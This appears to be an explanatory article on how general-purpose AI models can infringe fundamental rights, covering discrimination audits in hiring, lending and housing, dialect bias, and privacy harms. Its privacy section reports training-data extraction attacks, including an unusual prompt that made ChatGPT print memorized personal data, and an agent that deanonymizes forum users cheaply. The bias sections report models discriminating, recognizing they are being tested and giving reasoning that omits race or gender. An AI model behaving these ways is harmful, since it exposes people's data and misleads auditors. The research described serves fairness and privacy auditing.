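# How a general-purpose AI model's behavior could violate fundamental rights

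## General-purpose models, fundamental rights and private companies

A general-purpose AI model can do many tasks, and companies build it into many products. The same model may answer customers' questions for a bank, summarize records for a hospital and sort job applications for a retailer. Its behavior can affect fundamental rights, meaning the rights that constitutions, the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and human rights treaties protect. A model can score people lower because of their race or sex, reveal or invent facts about someone's private life, or refuse to discuss a lawful subject. It is often hard to determine whether the law forbids any of this, because fundamental rights developed mainly as limits on governments, while private companies build most of the models.

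### From the developer to the person affected

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than a hundred independent experts, distinguishes a model from a system. GPT-5 is a model that processes text, images and audio. ChatGPT is a system that puts several models behind a chat interface and adds web access, content processing and links to other applications. People usually use a model through a product, which several companies may have helped to build.

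Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, sorts those companies by role. The developer trains the model and puts it on the market. A fine-tuner trains it further, often on data from one field. An integrator builds it into a finished product and decides what the product is for; one of Teichmann's examples is a software firm that plugs a model into a tool for screening job applicants. The deployer is the organization that uses the product in its own work, such as an employer who buys that tool. One large company can fill all four roles, or four unconnected firms can fill one each. Article 3 of the EU AI Act uses "provider" both for the developer of a model and for a firm that sells an AI system built on someone else's model.

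The chain ends with the user, who types the request or reads the answer, and the person whom the answer affects. These are often the same person in an ordinary chat, but in hiring, the recruiter uses the tool and the answer affects the applicant, who may not know that a model read the application. The applicant has usually not accepted the developer's terms of service and has no contract with it, so the applicant cannot use a remedy that depends on one.

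### What shapes a model's behavior

The developer first collects and filters training data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the strengths of its internal connections, using billions or trillions of examples. The model learns patterns that nobody wrote down as rules, which can include associations in the data between certain names and certain jobs. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on chosen examples and rewards some outputs while penalizing others, often based on people's ratings.

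Integrators and deployers also shape the model's behavior by writing the system prompt, which the model receives before anything the user types, and by choosing the model's tools. In a hiring product, the system prompt might describe the job and the criteria for a good candidate. Web access lets the model look up an applicant's social media, and access to the employer's recruitment software lets it send the rejection itself.

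Some developers also publish a model specification, a written statement of how the model should behave and which instructions take priority. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's specification "an interface, not an implementation" because it describes the behavior OpenAI wants without specifying how training should produce it. The specification ranks instructions by source. Business customers and users can change its default rules but cannot override certain others.

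OpenAI gives several reasons why a model's behavior can differ from its specification. Training can lag behind the text or accidentally teach the model to do the opposite, and it cannot cover every situation that arises in real use. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in new situations. A specification that forbids discrimination is therefore good evidence of what the developer intended, but only weak evidence that the model treats people equally.

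### Interferences and violations

Thais, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs*, define human rights as internationally recognized entitlements that all people have because they are human, whatever their nationality or status. Binding treaties set out most of these rights. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) covers privacy, expression and equality before the law, and separate conventions cover racial discrimination and discrimination against women. Europe also has the European Convention on Human Rights and the EU Charter, and national constitutions have their own lists of rights. The UN committees that monitor the treaties publish General Comments, which interpret the treaties but are not formally binding. Much of the practical detail is in ordinary statutes on employment, equality and data protection.

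Most of these rights can lawfully be limited. Any limit on a right is an interference, and an interference that the law does not justify is a violation. For example, an employer who checks applicants' criminal records always interferes with their privacy. The law may well justify the check for a job in a nursery, but the same check may be a violation for a job stacking shelves. The usual test is proportionality, which requires the limit to pursue a legitimate aim, be suitable and necessary for achieving it, and strike a fair balance between that aim and what the person loses. A few rights, such as the right not to be tortured, can never be limited.

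Measuring a model's outputs cannot by itself establish a violation of fundamental rights. A test can show that a model treats two groups differently, or that it discloses personal data in one answer out of a thousand. Whether this is a violation also depends on the reason for it and on whether the law allows the company concerned to rely on that reason.

### Why companies are the hard case

*ICCPR General Comment 31* (2004), by the UN committee that monitors the ICCPR, says that the treaty's obligations bind states and "do not, as such, have direct horizontal effect". But a state meets its own obligations only if it also protects people against private persons and entities who would impair their rights. Lawyers call this duty a positive obligation. The treaty therefore usually affects a company indirectly, through whatever laws its government has passed.

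Horizontal effect is the legal effect of fundamental rights between private parties, rather than between a person and the state. It is direct when a person can rely on the right itself in a claim against another private party, and indirect when courts interpret private law, such as contract or tort, in light of the right.

Horizontal effect matters less where a statute already covers the conduct. *ICESCR General Comment No 24*, on a companion treaty about economic and social rights, points out that many national laws on non-discrimination, employment and consumer safety apply to businesses directly. A job applicant who sues an employer under such a law doesn't need to rely on the constitution. The hard cases are those that no statute covers, which might include a claim against a developer several steps removed from the applicant, or a claim about a chatbot that refuses to discuss a lawful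 political topic. In these cases the claimant has to rely on the right itself, and courts in different countries treat such claims very differently. Under international standards, businesses should respect rights whether or not national law requires it. The best known of these standards, the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, is soft law, so a claimant cannot enforce it directly in court.

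### One case from start to finish

Suppose an employer uses a product built on a general-purpose model to rank several hundred applicants, and applicants from one ethnic group end up lower on the list. Anyone who has to judge this, or to write a requirement that would prevent it, needs to settle six things:

1. which right the ranking touches
2. how large the gap is and where it comes from
3. whom the law binds
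4. what justification is open to them
5. what the model specification should contain
6. who in the chain must act

The order matters because the right determines what to measure, and the rule that binds a company also determines which justifications it may offer. A specification clause written before anyone considers those justifications would probably forbid too much, including lawful requirements that some groups meet less often than others.

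A real lawsuit resembles the example. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday, alleging that its screening technology discriminated by race, age and disability, as SHRM, the American association of human resources professionals, reported in July 2026. Companies that use Workday had rejected him for more than 100 jobs, sometimes in the middle of the night, and he concluded that software had made the decisions. The case concerns screening software, not general-purpose models as such, but it raises the same questions about the chain.

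The ranking concerns the right to equal treatment, whichever group loses. That right appears in Article 26 of the ICCPR, Article 21 of the EU Charter and the employment statutes of many countries. The ranking also concerns privacy if the model uses data that the applicant never supplied. Discrimination is direct if the model treats people worse because of a protected trait, and indirect if a neutral practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage without justification. The evidence differs between the two.

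A matched-pair audit tests for direct discrimination by changing one trait in an application, such as the name, and comparing the outputs. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran one on fourteen models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. A system prompt told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone screen. The two candidates in each pair differed only in having a distinctively Black or distinctively White name, and the gap is the "yes" rate for White-coded names minus the rate for Black-coded names. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, answered "yes" to only the White-coded candidate in 953 of 24,024 pairs and to only the Black-coded candidate in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. None of the thirteen models from 2024 or later significantly favored White-coded names. Nine of them favored Black-coded names, by up to 3.01 points, which Gao and colleagues also count as a failure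 of equal treatment.

The results of a yes-or-no test may not hold when a model ranks candidates. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, had five recent models rank candidates four at a time. In hiring, they found no racial gap that remained significant after statistical correction, and with extra data they could rule out an average penalty larger than about a twentieth of a place. But being listed first raised a candidate by about a tenth of a place, an effect at least comparable to any demographic effect they measured. If an employer's software lists one group's applications later, that alone could lower the group's rankings, so the employer has to test the product as it actually runs.

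*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, a 2026 paper on recruitment, cites earlier work by Raghavan and colleagues showing that a hiring tool can disadvantage a group even when its inputs leave out protected traits, so the employer must look beyond names and compare real outcomes by group too. The data needed for that comparison can be missing. Workday argues that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data obtained in the case do not record it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which summarizes the company's November filings.

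Employment discrimination law applies directly to the employer, but its application to the vendor is less clear. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin, who is hearing the Workday case, accepted that a vendor can act as the employer's agent, and so be covered by federal discrimination law, when its software performs a traditional hiring function such as screening or ranking. In June 2026, according to SHRM, the judge let claims under California law and a federal disability claim proceed but dismissed a separate claim of race-based disparate impact, the American counterpart of indirect discrimination. Workday answers that it is "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and that each customer switches on and configures the features. A hearing on whether applicants can sue as a group is set for March 9, 2027, and no court has yet found that the software discriminated. Even if the agency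 argument succeeds, it depends on the vendor doing the employer's screening, so it would be harder to apply to a developer that only supplied a general-purpose model.

**Justification.** If the model lowers an applicant's score because of ethnicity, the employer can rarely justify it, because most legal systems allow direct discrimination only in narrow exceptions. Neutral criteria are easier to justify. A hospital can require a nursing license even if fewer members of one group hold one, because the license serves patient safety and no milder requirement would be enough. The hospital would have more trouble defending a ranking based on resemblance to past employees, particularly if nobody there could explain which similarities counted.

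If an employer's system prompt asks for candidates under 40, a model's specification can deal with that by ranking a ban on unlawful discrimination above the customer's instructions. It can do much less about a gap between groups of candidates that nobody asked for. OpenAI notes that its models can rely only on what they can observe in the current interaction, but a difference of two points in a hundred does not show in any single shortlist. A general instruction to respect human rights would not help much either. Thais and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3, all since superseded, on scenarios about the right to water. The models scored around 50 to 57% overall on structured questions, and on the closed-form ones they did worst at detecting violations. A useful clause names the specific conduct, and someone who can see many outputs has to check whether the model complies.

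Teichmann argues that each party's duties should depend partly on what it can control and foresee. On that view, the developer should train the model to reduce known biases and pass on its test results, because nobody downstream can see the training data. The integrator decides how the product presents candidates and can shuffle the list so that no group benefits from its position. Only the employer knows the applicant pool and the job, and it can stop using the tool. The state has to make sure applicants can enforce the law even when they hold none of the evidence. This division assumes that each company knows how to do its part. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) interviewed providers, deployers and experts on high-risk AI in recruitment and other fields, and found that many did not know how to assess or reduce risks to rights systematically.

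## How a model can discriminate, and how to test for it

Tests of recent models rarely find the most obvious kind of discrimination, a lower score for a Black-sounding name on an otherwise identical application. Besides the hiring rankings, Vohra and Ravikiran tested lending and medical triage decisions, and they used ratings from 1 to 5 and yes-or-no answers as well as rankings. Their models included GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a gap that remained significant after statistical correction. In hiring, the average shortlisting rate was 56%, and the rates for Black-sounding and White-sounding names differed by 0.2 percentage points.

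But names are only one clue to a person's identity. Other studies from 2026 did find gaps for applicants who state a disability, people who write in African American English, and home buyers who mention their race.

Whether a gap counts as direct or indirect discrimination matters because direct discrimination is much harder to justify. US law draws a similar line between disparate treatment and disparate impact. But disparate treatment generally requires a discriminatory motive, while direct discrimination under EU law does not. A model has no motive to prove, so disparate impact is the more natural claim, but its future in US housing law is uncertain. Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026) note in *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* that the federal housing department proposed this year to withdraw its disparate impact rule and had not issued a final rule when they wrote.

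### Learned associations and proxies

If a model has learned from its pre-training text to associate certain names with certain jobs, the name on an application can change the probability that it answers "yes". GPT-3.5-turbo's behavior is consistent with this explanation. Besides preferring White-coded names, it favored men by 1.92 percentage points, according to Gao and colleagues. Software that searches résumés by numerical similarity can have the same problem. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* cites a 2024 audit by Wilson and Caliskan in which such a search favored White-associated names in 85% of comparisons. Direct discrimination fits these cases well, since the candidates differ only in a name that signals race or sex.

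Later training can stop an association from affecting a model's answers without removing it. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Google's open model Gemma 3 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name, and found no racial gap in approvals. But inside the model, the difference between the Black and White versions grew from layer to layer. The researchers could reverse almost all decisions of some kinds by amplifying that difference and adding it back into the middle layers. No lender does this, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone is being denied a loan because of the association. But the researchers could also make the model consistently biased by fine-tuning fewer than 6,000 of its roughly 12 billion parameters. An integrator who fine-tunes a model therefore can't rely on the developer's audit, even if that audit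 found no bias.

A model can infer a protected trait from a proxy, which is an unprotected detail such as a college, a dialect or, in a segregated city, a postcode. It then applies whatever it associates with the trait, so deleting names may change little. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, showed this with anonymized résumés. They added membership of an alumni network at Howard or Morehouse, both historically Black colleges, or at Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly White. The models favored candidates from the Black colleges. A college can signal other things, such as prestige, but the gap shrank when the researchers neutralized the models' internal representation of race.

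Dialect is the best-studied proxy. In the early landmark study, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested 12 models, the newest of them GPT-4. They showed each model tweets in African American English or standard American English and had it make predictions about the writer, without mentioning race. In hypothetical trials where such a text was the only evidence, the models convicted speakers of African American English 68.7% of the time and speakers of standard English 62.1% of the time. For first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases for speakers of African American English and 22.8% for speakers of standard English. They also matched African American English with less prestigious jobs. But when the researchers mentioned race explicitly, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive stereotypes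 of African Americans. Training on human feedback had improved what the models said about the group but left the dialect prejudice in place.

Those models are out of date, but newer ones show the same pattern. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, gave ten open-weight models 260 sentences in four varieties of English and measured how strongly each model linked the speaker with words such as "reliable" or "risky". All ten attached more negative words to African American English and Nigerian Pidgin than to standard American English. Nigerian Standard English, the variety used in schools and offices, did better than American English when the speaker was a prospective tenant and worse as the relationship became more personal. So the prestige of a variety seems to matter separately from the race of its speakers. However, the study measured word probabilities,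 which might never affect what a landlord's software does.

Decisions can show much smaller effects. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) took 1,000 real complaints to US financial companies and had two models rewrite each one in 36 styles that suggested writers of different ages, places, education and social status. Three AI systems then chose a remedy. Complaints written in the style of older, college-educated or higher-status people won money slightly more often, but no gap exceeded half a percentage point, and all three systems responded at least 49 times more strongly to relevant facts than to style. Rewriting every complaint in one plain style before the decision removed most of GPT-4o-mini's education and status gaps. The same fix reversed two gaps in another system, so a company has to test the fix as well as the model.

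The legal distinction between direct and indirect discrimination is hard to apply to proxies. A model that marks someone down because it has inferred their race seems to discriminate directly. One that rewards formal prose from anybody applies a neutral criterion, which could only be indirect discrimination. The two can look the same from the outputs alone. Courts have sometimes treated a perfect proxy as the trait itself. In *Dekker* (1990), the EU's Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, since the reason can apply only to women. No dialect or college tracks a group that closely. Some traits that writing style reveals may also not be protected at all. Article 21 of the EU Charter lists language, social origin and property, while the main US federal employment statute names none of them.

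### Unequal quality and unequal advice

A model learns less about a language or dialect that is rare in its training data, so it makes more mistakes with it. People who use that language or dialect then get worse service, even if the model attaches no stereotype to them. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested which continuation of a passage six models rated as more likely. All six rated standard American English as more likely, even after a passage in African American English. The results varied more when the models had to choose between two continuations. After African American English, Phi-4 chose the standard version 59.9% of the time, while Gemma 3 chose the African American English version 63.4% of the time.

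Speech input adds a second source of error, because mistakes in transcribing an accent carry over to any system that uses the transcript. Abdullah and Orji cite a 2017 study by Tatman that found significantly more transcription errors for Scottish speakers. They also describe a study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by Fleisig and colleagues, in which native speakers of several less favored varieties of English found replies to those varieties more stereotyping and condescending than replies to standard English.

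Indirect discrimination is the closest category here, since everyone gets the same model and some groups get less from it. The claimant has to connect the language variety to a protected group and show a real disadvantage. The disadvantage is hard to show if the only harm is a slightly clumsier answer, and much easier if someone was turned down for a job because of speech recognition errors in an interview. The deployer would probably reply that no better tool exists for that language, but that defense is weak if it could have offered a human interviewer.

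A chatbot can also answer the same question differently for different users because it has stored their name or they have mentioned their background. In an OpenAI study, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) reran real ChatGPT requests under different user names and used a language model to compare the replies. They found no significant difference in quality between groups. Harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of pairs of replies overall, but in more than 2% for story writing with GPT-3.5-turbo. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* acknowledges that the study dealt mainly with English text, common US names, two genders and four racial and ethnic groups. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, the safety report published with the model, still includes an evaluation of this type.

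A model that shows little discrimination on average can still show a strong effect in one kind of request. Samad and colleagues had seven older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, recommend ZIP codes to home buyers in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles and New York. The requests differed only in whether the buyer was Black, Hispanic, White or of unstated race. Some models steered buyers toward areas with more residents of their own group when race was the only detail given about them. Adding housing preferences, such as a short commute or a safe area, typically increased the number of models that did so. Models apparently recommended different areas for the same preference depending on the buyer's race.

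The US Fair Housing Act forbids racial steering, and a model that picks neighborhoods by the buyer's stated race fits the definition of direct discrimination well. Most advice is harder to classify. Users see only their own answer, so they can't compare it with what others receive, and it may be unclear which of two answers is worse. Eloundou and colleagues mention that a chatbot might recommend an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name. The recommendation relies on a stereotype, but a court might struggle to find that it disadvantages the user.

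### Overcorrection

Post-training teaches a model to avoid prejudice, but it can overcorrect and make the model favor groups that usually face discrimination. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) gave 29 models candidate profiles for 177 occupations that explicitly stated qualifications and demographic traits. Post-trained models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, but they selected disabled candidates 6% less often than non-disabled ones.

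To find the cause, Wang and colleagues compared ten post-trained models with versions of the same models that had only been pre-trained. Post-training made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large and the disability penalty about two and a half times as large. They attribute this pattern to training examples that neglect disability. In the one model family whose training data they could inspect, safety examples that argued for a group's equal standing were 40% less common for disability than for race. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence from training data comes from a single model family.

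This finding is compatible with OpenAI's study, in which models showed roughly 3 to 12 times less bias after reinforcement learning than before it, because the two studies measured different things. Training can remove stereotypes from stories and advice while making a hiring decision more sensitive to a stated race.

A preference for a historically disadvantaged group is still direct discrimination against the people it disadvantages. In the US, the Supreme Court held in *Ames* (2025) that members of majority groups need not meet a higher standard of proof. EU law allows some positive action, but an employer has to adopt it deliberately and within limits, so an accidental preference in a model wouldn't qualify. A model may discriminate less than people do, but that isn't a defense. In the earlier field experiments that Wang and colleagues used for comparison, human employers gave equally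 qualified Black candidates 32% fewer positive responses and disabled candidates 41% fewer.

The law often requires employers to make adjustments for disabled applicants, so treating a disabled applicant exactly like everyone else can itself be unlawful. A test that only compares scores on identical applications would miss this.

### Designing a matched-pair audit

Researchers used matched pairs to test human employers long before they used them to test models. In 2004 Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, and résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Because the paired résumés are otherwise equivalent, a difference too large to be chance must come from the trait that changed. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) calls the method the gold standard for causal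 claims about discrimination, but notes that auditors need dozens of matched résumés for each family of jobs and have to repeat the work whenever the model changes.

The first design choice is how to signal the trait. Names are realistic but weak signals, and they suggest social class as well as race. An explicit statement of race is a strong signal, but few job applications contain one. Dialect reveals biases that names do not, but rewriting a text in dialect can change its content. Priest had two other models check the rewritten complaints, and one flagged material changes of fact in 3.3% of them, the other in 11.7%.

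Context matters at least as much. Karvonen and Marks began with the short scenarios of earlier studies and told the models not to discriminate, and racial gaps stayed close to zero. They then kept the same instructions and added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, as a real employer might. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash offered interviews to Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than to White candidates. The gap disappeared when the models had to reason in writing before deciding, then returned when the researchers told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps across the study reached 12 percentage points and always favored Black over White candidates and women over men, even after the researchers cut the diversity language from Meta's description.

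Newer models may behave differently from these 2025 models, but testers still can't assume that a clean result on a bare prompt predicts the result on a realistic one, because here it did not. Instructions in the prompt were also a poor remedy. Editing the open models' internal representations of race and gender worked better and kept gaps below 2.5 points, but only someone with access to a model's internals can do that.

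The outcome can be a yes-or-no decision, a score or a ranking, depending on the product. Rankings need extra care. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank otherwise identical candidates and allowed ties, the models always tied them, whether the candidates differed in race or only in a hobby. To get informative results, the researchers had to mix candidates of different quality and rotate which group received the stronger profiles.

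Sample size determines how small a gap an audit can detect. Most pairs carry no information about the gap because both candidates get the same answer. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the candidates got different answers in fewer than 6% of Gao and colleagues' pairs. Researchers can check an audit's sensitivity by planting a known gap and seeing whether the method finds it. Vohra and Ravikiran reliably recovered large planted gaps in triage rankings, but not gaps of a tenth of a place or less. Their finding of no racial gap in triage rankings is therefore weaker than the one in hiring.

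### Why audits disagree

The findings differ partly because the models tested date from different periods. Gao and colleagues' audit found that the gender gap, like the racial gap, changed direction after 2023. Ten of the twelve newer models they tested on gender favored women, by up to 5.80 points. Changes in post-training could explain the shift, and Wang and colleagues' before-and-after comparison supports this explanation.

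Dialect studies keep finding a penalty for African American English, and dates don't explain why. Hofmann and colleagues argued that developers know about open racism and train against it, but common training sets contain no examples that teach a model to treat dialects equally. On that view, a model can favor a Black-sounding name and still mark down a Black applicant for writing in African American English. Open and hidden bias may be less separate than this suggests. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence and politeness. When the models compared the tweets side by side, naming the dialect often made the bias worse.

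The same study found that side-by-side comparison increased bias even without labels. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect was about 52% larger than when the model rated each tweet alone. Lukk (2026) had reported a similar effect for names in a study of charitable aid, where models favored minority applicants in single ratings but penalized some of them in rankings. Vohra and Ravikiran tried to reproduce that reversal in hiring, lending and triage but could not. So the format of the question affects bias in some settings, but nobody can yet predict which ones.

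Studies of AI models in lending have produced widely different results. Tripathy and Buckmann found no gap by applicant name. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 approved minority applicants 6 percentage points more often when the application stated ethnicity. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) found gaps against one social group that were larger than the racial gaps in historical lending data. The three studies used different models and prompts, so they don't contradict one another, but none of them can replace a test of a particular lender's product.

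### How large a gap has to be

Suppose a tool selects 40% of the CVs from one group and 36% from another. US agencies screen for disparate impact with the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest rate. Here the ratio is 36/40, or 0.90, so the tool passes.

Now suppose there were 5,000 CVs in each group. The overall selection rate is 38%, and the standard error of the gap, a measure of how much it would typically vary by chance, is

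√(0.38 × 0.62 × (1/5,000 + 1/5,000)) ≈ 0.0097

or just under one percentage point. The gap of four points is therefore 4.1 standard errors. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 20,000 tries. At the first group's rate, another 200 people in the second group would have got through.

With only 100 CVs per group, the same rates would give a gap of 0.6 standard errors, which is too small to be evidence of a real difference. Small samples can also fail the rule by chance. If a tool selects 8 of 20 people from one group and 6 of 20 from the other, the ratio is 0.75, but the difference is only two people. An auditor should therefore report both the ratio, which measures the size of the gap, and the standard error, which indicates how sure one can be that the gap exists.

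The ratio also depends on how selective the process is. In the 2004 résumé experiment, the gap was only about three percentage points, but callbacks were so rare that the ratio was about 0.67, which clearly fails the four-fifths rule. A small gap can also be statistically significant. GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.12 points was more than 13 standard errors from zero, because a matched-pair design removes most of the noise. Priest notes that the four-fifths rule allows smaller differences to count as adverse impact. A tool that passes the four-fifths test can still discriminate unlawfully, and EU law has no such fixed threshold.

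### From test results to real decisions

If the 10,000 CVs came from real applicants, even a gap of 4.1 standard errors would not show whether the groups differed in, say, experience or the tool penalized one of them. A matched-pair audit can distinguish these explanations because the candidates are identical except for their group, but it provides little evidence about indirect discrimination. A tool could treat every matched pair equally and still reject most members of a group because it requires unbroken employment. Neither method shows whether recruiters follow the tool's advice or overrule it.

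Raman, Chabot and Popken (2025), in *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI*, criticize audits more generally because many take place under artificial conditions, far from the setting in which people use the system. A language model may also recognize that it is being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models what a comparison of identical candidates had been for, the models answered that it was a fairness or bias test 89% of the time, compared with 2% for disguised comparisons. Recognition doesn't prove that a model changed its answers, but it gives auditors good reason to use disguised comparisons.

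A reviewer cannot rely on a model's own explanations to reveal discrimination. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's race or gender changed. The model's written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

Discrimination is even harder to show in an individual case. In Priest's study, two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time, and most of that variation had little to do with the kind of person the writing style suggested. Discrimination law offers little help to someone who lost because of an arbitrary choice of words. Because answers can vary this way, a rejected applicant who resubmits the same CV under another name and gets a "yes" has not yet shown discrimination. The applicant would have to repeat the test many times and check how often the answer changes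 when the name stays the same.

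## How a model can violate privacy and reputation

A single answer from a model can violate someone's privacy or damage their reputation, whereas discrimination is often visible only across many outputs. As in hiring, the person harmed may not be the user and may never find out what the answer contained.

Article 17 of the ICCPR protects people against arbitrary or unlawful interference with their privacy and against unlawful attacks on their reputation. The EU Charter protects private life in Article 7 and personal data in Article 8. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) imposes duties directly on companies, so they can't easily argue that these rights concern only the state. *The hybrid nature of horizontality in EU Data Protection Law* (Canto Moniz, 2025) describes the GDPR as a way of applying the Article 8 right to relationships between private parties. The GDPR defines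 personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, which includes a home address even if it appears on a public website, and a false statement about a named person.

### Memorized personal data

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text. It learns only general patterns from most passages, but it memorizes some word for word and can complete them when given the beginning. If the passage is an email signature, the completion may include a phone number. Such completions can violate the privacy of people in the training data, who usually don't know they are there.

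A language model can reveal personal information memorized from its training data. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this on GPT-2. The researchers generated a large amount of text, picked out 1,800 samples that looked memorized, and confirmed that 604 came verbatim from the training data. Forty-six of these named individuals outside news stories, and 32 contained contact details. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that ChatGPT's post-training had hidden memorization without removing it. An unusual prompt made the model drop its chat style and print training text. For about $200, the researchers recovered more than 10,000 distinct memorized passages, and about 17% of the outputs they tested contained memorized personal information.

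Larger models memorize more, and text that appears many times in the training data is more likely to be memorized, according to the research that *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reviews. Extracting memorized data doesn't always require a sophisticated attack. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) gave open models from the Pythia family the text that came just before 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses in their training data. The version with 6.9 billion parameters reproduced 13.6% of them exactly, and the smallest version reproduced 2.7%.

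Such tests may overstate how much a model has memorized. If a prompt contains a person's name and their employer's web domain, a model can often guess the email address without ever having seen it. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) controlled for such clues across 32 languages and concluded that they explain much of the leakage measured in earlier studies. Whether a model memorized or guessed an address matters for the legal dispute over whether the model itself contains personal data, though it may not matter to the person whose address is revealed. It also matters for the remedy, because deleting a record from the training data won't stop a model from guessing the address correctly.

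Fine-tuning adds a risk that the developer can't see. An integrator might train a model on patients' letters to write summaries, without intending it to reproduce the letters. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) tested this situation and found that personal details could still be extracted even when they had appeared only in the inputs. How often a detail appeared poorly predicted whether the model would reveal it, contrary to the usual finding for pre-training. The integrator therefore can't assume that a diagnosis is safe because it was mentioned only once.

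### Inferred traits and identities

A model can also reveal personal facts that nobody wrote down, by inferring them from other details. Someone who complains online about waiting to make a "hook turn" probably lives in Melbourne, where drivers make that unusual turn at many junctions. This example comes from *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), the first study to measure the problem at scale. The researchers gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for traits such as location, income and sex. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and one of its top three guesses was right about 95% of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human labelers. Human labelers also supplied the answer key, by reading the same profiles with the help of web search, so these figures partly measure agreement with the labelers' guesses.

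A model can also infer people's traits from their photos, even when they don't appear in them. Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues (2024) tested models on such photos in *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models*, and the best model inferred the owners' traits with 77.6% accuracy.

A model can sometimes also identify the person behind an anonymous text. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers summarized each user's posts, removed names and other direct identifiers, and had an AI agent with web access look for the person. The agent named 226 users correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The same approach also appeared to identify 9 of 33 scientists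 from interview transcripts that Anthropic had partly redacted before publishing, although the researchers had to judge those matches by hand.

Lermen and colleagues built a cheaper pipeline for larger numbers of accounts. It extracts clues from posts, searches for similar profiles and has a model check the best candidates. When they tuned it so that 99% of its matches were correct, it found 45.1% of the links between Hacker News and LinkedIn accounts. An older method without language models found 0.1%. The pipeline found only 2.8% of the links on a harder task, which was to match the same person's accounts across film discussions on Reddit.

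These results probably overstate the danger to someone who is careful. People who link their LinkedIn profile aren't trying to hide, as the researchers acknowledge, and in most of their tests every target had a match to find. A skilled investigator could already have followed the same clues. But pseudonymous users have mostly relied on nobody spending hours to identify them, and that protects them much less now that it costs only a few dollars a profile.

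Suppose an insurer has a model infer a sensitive trait for one million people from their public posts, and the model is right 90% of the time. It exposes 900,000 people, who lose control over something they may have chosen not to disclose. It also mislabels 100,000 people, who may pay more for insurance because the model got the trait wrong. Raising the accuracy to 99% would reduce the number of people mislabeled to 10,000 but increase the number exposed to 990,000.

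When a trait is rare, a larger share of the people a model flags don't have it. If 1% of the million have an illness, a model that is right 90% of the time for both sick and healthy people flags 9,000 who have it and 99,000 who don't, so only one in twelve of those flagged is ill.

EU law gives extra protection to data about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. In *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), the Court of Justice held that this protection extends to data that reveal such a trait indirectly. The case concerned a public declaration of interests that named an official's partner, which could reveal the official's sexual orientation. An illness that a model infers from complaints about tiredness would probably count as health data too. The insurer would then need one of the law's narrow exceptions. One exception covers sensitive information that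 the person clearly intended to make public, but complaining of tiredness in a public post does not show an intention to disclose an illness.

### False statements about real people

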